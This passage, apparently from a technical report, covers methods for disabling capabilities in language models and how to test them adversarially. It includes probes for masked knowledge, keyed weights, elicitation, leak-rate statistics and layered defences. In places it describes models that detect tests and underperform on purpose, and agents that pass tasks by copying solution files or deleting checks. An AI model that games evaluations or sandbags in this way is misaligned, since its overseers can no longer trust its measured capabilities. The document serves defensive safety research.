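To test the selective profiles, Vanagas and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer's activations using the search half of the questions, then scored them on the unseen half. As a control, they trained the same probes on shuffled answers. They based this check on *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which used tasks that only the probe could learn. They also built an example of pure masking by leaving the model unrestricted and scrambling its scores for the four answer letters.

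On unseen questions, the gap between the model's drop in accuracy and the probe's was 13% of its size under pure masking for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that, at usable settings, the restrictions remove knowledge rather than mask it, as far as their probes can tell.

This conclusion is too generous. Another of the paper's tests trained a probe at every layer. If the knowledge had gone, probe accuracy should have dropped at the restricted layers, but the knowledge passed through all of them and was still readable at the final layer. The two findings are compatible because the profiles suppressed so little. The masking measure compares two falls in accuracy, so it is small when both falls are small. At most, it shows that the restrictions didn't hide the few points of biology accuracy that disappeared. The model kept the knowledge behind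 the other 36 points above chance and used it in its answers.

*Before the Choice* (2026) notes that a model may not use everything a probe can decode, but that gives little reassurance when the model still answers correctly. A probe can also miss knowledge that is present. The chemistry probe scored only 34.3% on the unrestricted model, which answered 47.8% of the questions correctly. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained tiny networks to stop reporting a feature. In some cases, a linear probe did barely better than chance, while more flexible predictors could still detect the feature.

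Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that a representation can't be highly useful for its intended task while preventing anyone from inferring anything else. Their proof covers hiding every other attribute at once, so it leaves open whether a developer could hide one chosen subject.

### A masking detector that failed

Probes require access to a model's activations, so an outside auditor would prefer a test that needs only the model's answers. Vanagas and colleagues proposed one and committed to it before looking at the unseen questions. They predicted that a profile that only masked a subject would lose some of its suppression when combined with other profiles, so profiles that lost more suppression should have larger masking gaps.

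The prediction fit the search half well but not the unseen half. Across thirteen profiles, the correlation between the two quantities was 0.88 on the search half, which would arise by chance about 1 time in 10,000. On the unseen half, it was −0.39, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The explanation is that both quantities were measured on the search half of the questions, which the researchers had already used to select the profiles and train the probes. This distorted both measurements in related ways. The researchers reported the failure and withdrew the detector.

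### Permissions in published weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that lowering the rank, like ablating at runtime, offers no protection once a developer publishes the weights.

Their alternative uses a secret key to rearrange about 5% of the weights, swapping attention heads and MLP neurons between layers. They train a model from scratch to work in both the public and the keyed arrangement, then teach it the restricted material only in the keyed one, penalizing changes to its behavior in the public one. Anyone can download the weights, but only users with the key can rearrange them to access the restricted material.

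In a 180-million-parameter model, the keyed arrangement learned 400 facts about invented people, and the public arrangement recalled none of them. After 100 training passes on half of the material, the public arrangement still recalled none of the other half. Applying 90% of the key also recovered almost nothing. These results are much cleaner than those from rank restrictions. However, a developer can't add the key to a finished model, and the largest model tested had 650 million parameters.

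El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof and didn't test an attacker who searches systematically for the key. A simple detector could also partly identify, from the weights, which ones the key moves. If a key leaks, a company that hosts its model can cancel a customer's access, but it can't change the key for weights that people have already downloaded.

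## How to test a switch adversarially

A developer who wants to rely on a switch has to search for its failures as hard as an attacker would. Government guidance covers only part of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, explains how to measure what a model can do but leaves out attacks on safeguards and the special problems of testing agents. The draft that NIST, the US standards institute, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also covers only automated benchmarks. A tester has to combine the rules in both documents with the controls that researchers have developed for ablation and unlearning.

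### The claim and the definition of a leak

The test begins with a claim specific enough to be proved false. For example, a developer might claim that a customer with query access, 40 hours and 10,000 requests can't get a hosted model to write a working program. Unless the claim states the attacker's access and effort, nobody can tell what a pass means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because its framework listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools as elicitation methods but didn't relate them to the effort a likely attacker would make. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires at least a list of the elicitation methods behind each result.

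The tester also has to define what counts as a leak. For tool use, a leak is any output that a simple program could turn into the forbidden action, including a request in an unfamiliar format, a command written in prose, or a call that begins halfway through a reply. The output counts as a leak even if the surrounding software refuses to run it, because that software is a separate barrier and needs its own test.

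For code, a program that passes its tests is an obvious leak. A broken program or a plan in English may also be a leak if it gives real help. To find out, the tester can give the output to a weaker model and check whether that model does better than it does with the task description alone. If it does, the output is a leak.

A persuasion leak has to be measured by comparing groups, because no single output can be marked as a leak. The switch leaks if the blocked model changes opinions or actions more than a neutral conversation does. The tester should set a tolerated effect in advance, say one point on a 100-point scale, and pass the switch only if the whole 95% interval lies below it. A small trial that finds no significant effect doesn't meet this standard. Judging by the precision of the experiment with elite debaters, the test would need about 6,000 conversations to have a 90% chance of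 passing a model with no influence.

### Measuring the full model under strong elicitation

Testing starts by measuring the full model, with the capability available. If the full model can't do the tasks, the blocked model will fail them too, and the switch will look perfect. To avoid this, Vanagas and colleagues included a subject only if the full model beat guessing by at least five points, with a confidence interval that excluded guessing.

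Testers then need to elicit the blocked model's capabilities separately. As the International Network points out, a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. A tester who finds the best prompt for the full model and reuses it on the blocked model will probably overstate the effect of the switch.

Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which changing the elicitation affected results on some agentic tasks much more than changing the model version did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger token budgets, compressed records of earlier work and repeated attempts at an answer. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity, and the paper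 warns that fixed budgets can increasingly understate capability as models advance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reaches the same conclusion in *More compute, more capability*. The Decoder reports in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that success rates rose by up to 25%, and that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute.

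A tester should plot the leak rate in the same way. A short limit is especially likely to make a switch look more effective than it is, because an agent may need time to recover from the intervention. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in this way when it abandoned an off-topic answer and started again.

Even with a large budget, prompting may not be enough to bring out a dangerous capability. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that the developer has a stronger case for safety if reinforcement learning can't bring it out either. It also warns that a model which recognises the purpose of the training may avoid showing what it can do.

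A model that recognises a test can produce a misleading zero even when no switch has been applied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how the measured rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0%, but rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested. That test measured a propensity, but a model could also hold back on a test of capability. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so the absence of any such remark is weak reassurance.

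### Fixing the switch before opening the final data

Once developers see the final test data, they can hardly avoid adjusting the switch to fit them. The International Network calls tuning on the reported data one of the commonest and most serious mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, which testers read closely;
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
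- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which nobody opens until the tuning is finished.

These shares are rules of thumb, and a leak test needs a large evaluation set. If a tester wants 3,000 tasks for the final test and reserves a quarter of the items for it, the full collection must contain 12,000. It would be more sensible to decide how many items tuning needs and reserve the rest for the final test.

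Before anyone opens the evaluation set, the developer should record the features, layers, clamp values and thresholds, and the tester should record the attacks and pass mark. This matters because effects in the rank-limiting experiments shrank or reversed on unseen questions. The precaution takes little computing power. In that project, most of the computing after training went into searching for profiles, while measuring the finished ones took minutes.

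An outside body could hold the final test data, which would remove the temptation to look at it. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have never encountered. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with models that process images and text, so it doesn't yet offer a test for switches.

### Comparing with other ablations

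A fall in the blocked capability could come from general damage to the model. The basic control for this disables an equal number of random features, matched for layer and typical activity. The chance that the chosen set would suppress the capability more than all the random sets by luck is 1 in 20 with 19 random sets, and 1 in 100 with 99.

A random set of features of equal size may do almost nothing, so a second control should match the amount of damage. For the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in effect on the task, effect on the model's output scores and depth in the network. This control tests whether the result depends on the chosen components or whether any equally disruptive ablation would produce it.

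Developers should also run the same search on the control as on the switch. When Vanagas and colleagues gave their search the sites that seemed least selective, it still found settings with reasonable suppression. A developer who compares an optimised switch with a few unoptimised random sets may therefore mistake the benefit of searching for evidence that the features carry the capability.

### Changing the wording, language, format and tools

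Next, the tester varies the model's input. Five wordings, four languages, four output formats and three sets of tool definitions give 240 combinations. Some should include something the developer left out of the search entirely, such as a language or call format, because a new example in a familiar format is a much easier test. Under the framework that received half marks, models built for Arabic or Hindi output may be tested in those languages, but an attacker can use any language the model understands.

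An average across these combinations can hide a complete failure. If the switch never works in one of the 240 and always works in the others, the average leak rate is about 0.4%, but an attacker who finds the weak combination succeeds every time. The tester should report the worst result as well as the average. With only a few trials per combination, some combinations will look bad by chance, so the tester should rerun the worst ones on fresh tasks before drawing a conclusion.

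### Searching for what survives

If the switch passes, the tester looks for backups by measuring which components have become more important since the removal, as conditional co-ablation does. If the developer then expands the switch to remove a backup too, they have to freeze the new version, and the tester needs unopened data for the next final test. It is more efficient to run the main search for backups on the tuning set and use this later search as a check.

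Next, the tester should measure the masking gap with a probe trained on separate data and checked against shuffled answers. A failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

The next attack is retraining, with the ablation left running if the attacker couldn't remove it. The tester states a budget of examples, training steps and settings to try, then compares the blocked model with one that never learned the skill. One useful measure is

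saving = 1 − (examples the blocked model needs) / (examples the untaught model needs)

If the untaught model needs 1,000 examples to reach a given score and the blocked model needs only 50, or 95% fewer, most of the skill was probably still there. If the two models need about the same number, the blocked model had to learn the skill almost from the beginning. Deeb and Roger's test serves the same purpose for knowledge.

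A comparison model that never learned the capability is hard to get. For tool use, a developer can keep a copy from before the model's tool training, though that copy may have picked up some of the skill from ordinary text. For code and persuasion, no such copy exists, because both appear throughout the original training data. The developer would have to train two smaller models, one of them on data with examples of the skill filtered out, and assume that the result also holds for the full-size model.

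The choice of attacks matters more than their number. When Che and colleagues compared eleven attacks on unlearned models, three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in their success. Attacks of similar design tended to succeed on the same models. Ten versions of one prompt search are therefore a narrower test than a prompt search, a fine-tuning run and a perturbation of the activations used together.

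### Collateral damage and later updates

The tester measures how much the switch, in its final form, reduces other abilities, and compares the losses with limits set before the test. The most informative tasks are the permitted ones closest to the blocked ability, such as maths for a coding switch, structured forms for a tool-use switch, and explanation for a persuasion switch. An average over many tasks can hide a large loss on one of these.

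A test may show no significant loss only because it was too small. If two models each answer 70% of their own set of 500 questions correctly, the 95% interval for the difference is about 6 points either way, so the switch could still have lowered accuracy by 5 points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the interval a lot, because it removes the variation in difficulty between the two sets.

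The test results apply to one version of the model running on one system. An error in the prompt template or a change by the hosting company can alter the model's behaviour, so the tester needs to test the copy that customers will use and repeat the tests after every update. Developers learn something from each final result, so a frequently updated model regularly needs new tasks.

### Whole agent tasks

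Tests that score single answers miss failures that develop over several steps. A blocked agent may look up what it lacks, split a forbidden job into permitted parts, copy the format of an earlier call or try again after an error. The vector that stopped every tool call on short matched prompts left most calls in place in the long telecoms tasks.

Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. If each run independently has a 2% chance of a leak, ten runs have an 18% chance of at least one. Pass@k is the right measure for an attacker who can retry and recognise success, but the average over single runs better describes an ordinary customer.

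Neither figure shows how a run succeeded or failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists software bugs among the problems that pass rates conceal. These bugs make the developer's switch look more effective than it is, because an agent that fails when a tool crashes appears to have been blocked. Cheating can make the switch look less effective than it is. Agents sometimes pass by copying a solution file left in the test environment or removing a check that their program fails. Copying a solution counts as a leak if the developer claims that the agent can't deliver a working program, but not if the claim is only that the model can't write code.

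Testers have to read transcripts, especially of odd or failed runs. They can use another model to scan the rest, after checking its judgements against human ones. Transcripts may become less informative if models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

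The runs with the full model are the most dangerous in the sequence, because the capability is available and the testers are trying hard to bring it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents that followed a misconfiguration, and another at AISI, where testers had deliberately given the agent internet access. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of the paused ones.

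### What a run of zeros proves

Suppose every trial has the same probability p of a leak and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is therefore about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak. A few leaks raise the bounds as follows.

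| Leaks seen | Upper bound after 300 trials | Upper bound after 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Even the best result in the table may be too weak for a busy service. At a leak rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one leak in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. To show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 5%, a tester would need about 58,000 trials without a leak.

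The trials must also be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if a task either always leaks or never does, they amount to only 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. In between, for m runs per task and a correlation ρ between runs on the same task, a common approximation is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the bound is about 5%. In a February 2026 report, NIST recommends statistical models that can separate such sources of variation, and tests them on 22 language models. But if there are no leaks, we can't estimate from the results how strongly leaks would cluster, so counting tasks is safer than counting runs.

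Grading errors weaken the bound further. If an automatic grader catches only 80% of leaks, 300 runs with nothing flagged give a bound of about 1.25% instead of 1%. A tester can estimate the grader's error rate by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample that includes known leaks.

These tests are expensive to run on agents. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) says some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and offers a tool that stops testing once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This approach is harder to apply to rare leaks. After 300 clean trials, the estimate has stayed at zero throughout, but the true rate could still be ten times a target of 0.1%.

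### When someone is searching for a leak

The bounds describe the average leak rate on inputs like those in the test. An attacker chooses inputs that leak, so the average is almost no help in predicting how often attacks will succeed.

If 100 of a million possible phrasings of a request always get through, the average leak rate is 0.01%. A tester who tries 3,000 phrasings at random has a 74% chance of missing all 100 and reporting an upper bound of 0.1%. An attacker who finds one can use it every time and publish it for others. The space of real prompts is far larger. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

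The attacker also learns from failed attempts, because a partial answer or an odd refusal suggests what to try next. The attempts are therefore neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Running more random trials doesn't account for this, though it does give a better estimate of how often the switch fails for ordinary customers.

An adversarial result needs to state the attackers' effort, including the number of teams, their skills and access, the hours they spent and the requests they made. The tester can still use statistics by counting whole attacks instead of prompts. If 30 teams work separately within the same budget and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%. That is a much weaker claim than a 0.1% leak rate, but it is closer to what the developer needs to know. The bound applies only to similar teams, and it is less reliable if they all used the same published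 methods.

### What developers rely on now

Anthropic's published safeguards against misuse rely heavily on classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a programme that pays outsiders who find ways past them. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of participants in that programme combined. In October it reported that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated attack system with programmes run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is the right kind of test because it targets a named safeguard and uses a strong human comparison, but it covers classifiers, not internal switches.

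Anthropic uses models' internals for monitoring. Lindsey says the interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. This work includes white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support monitors in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

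Monitoring a behaviour is easier than switching it off, because a monitor only has to detect the behaviour, and a false alarm may require only a second look. A switch has to prevent the behaviour without harming anything else. If the team that works most closely with these tools won't yet rely on them for detection, a developer has little reason to rely on feature ablation as the main barrier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind, where the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure practical progress.

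### Combining a switch with a software block

For tool use, the natural design puts the software block first and treats the switch as a second barrier. The software holds a list of permitted actions for each customer and rejects everything else. The switch makes the model less likely to ask for a forbidden action. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(block fails) × P(switch fails, given that the block has failed)

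Suppose the block fails once in 1,000 attempts and the switch once in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100,000 attempts. If the switch fails half the time when the block does, they fail together once in 2,000 attempts, 50 times as often.

Accidental failures can be close to independent. Whether a network connection is misconfigured has nothing to do with whether an unusual phrase activates a feature, so a switch could catch some of what a bad configuration lets through. This is true only if the two barriers have separate controls, because if a single setting marks a customer as trusted and opens both, one mistake disables them together.

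Failures of the switch and the software barrier are no longer independent when an attacker targets both. The attacker can look for a prompt that defeats the switch and a gap in the software, then use them together. The switch still adds to the attacker's work, but multiplying the two ordinary failure rates would greatly overstate the protection.

The barriers can also interfere with each other. Suppose a switch disrupts the usual call format and causes the model to write commands in prose. If the software checks only structured calls, but another program extracts commands from text, those commands will bypass the check. The software should therefore block actions at the point where they run, so that the block covers every route to them.

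For code handed over as text and for persuasion, the other barrier is usually a classifier, which may miss the same rewordings as the switch. A tester can measure this overlap by collecting attacks that get past the switch and trying them on the other barrier. If 300 separately developed attacks get past the switch and none gets past the other barrier, the upper bound on the overlap is about 1% for attacks of that kind. Directly confirming a joint failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no joint failure.

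Developers can also use the software block to measure how often the switch leaks under real traffic. Each forbidden call the block rejects is one the switch failed to prevent, so a log of these calls gives a running leak rate. A sudden rise may mean that an update has weakened the switch or that someone has found a way around it. The log misses any calls the software doesn't recognise, so testers still need to read samples of the model's ordinary text.
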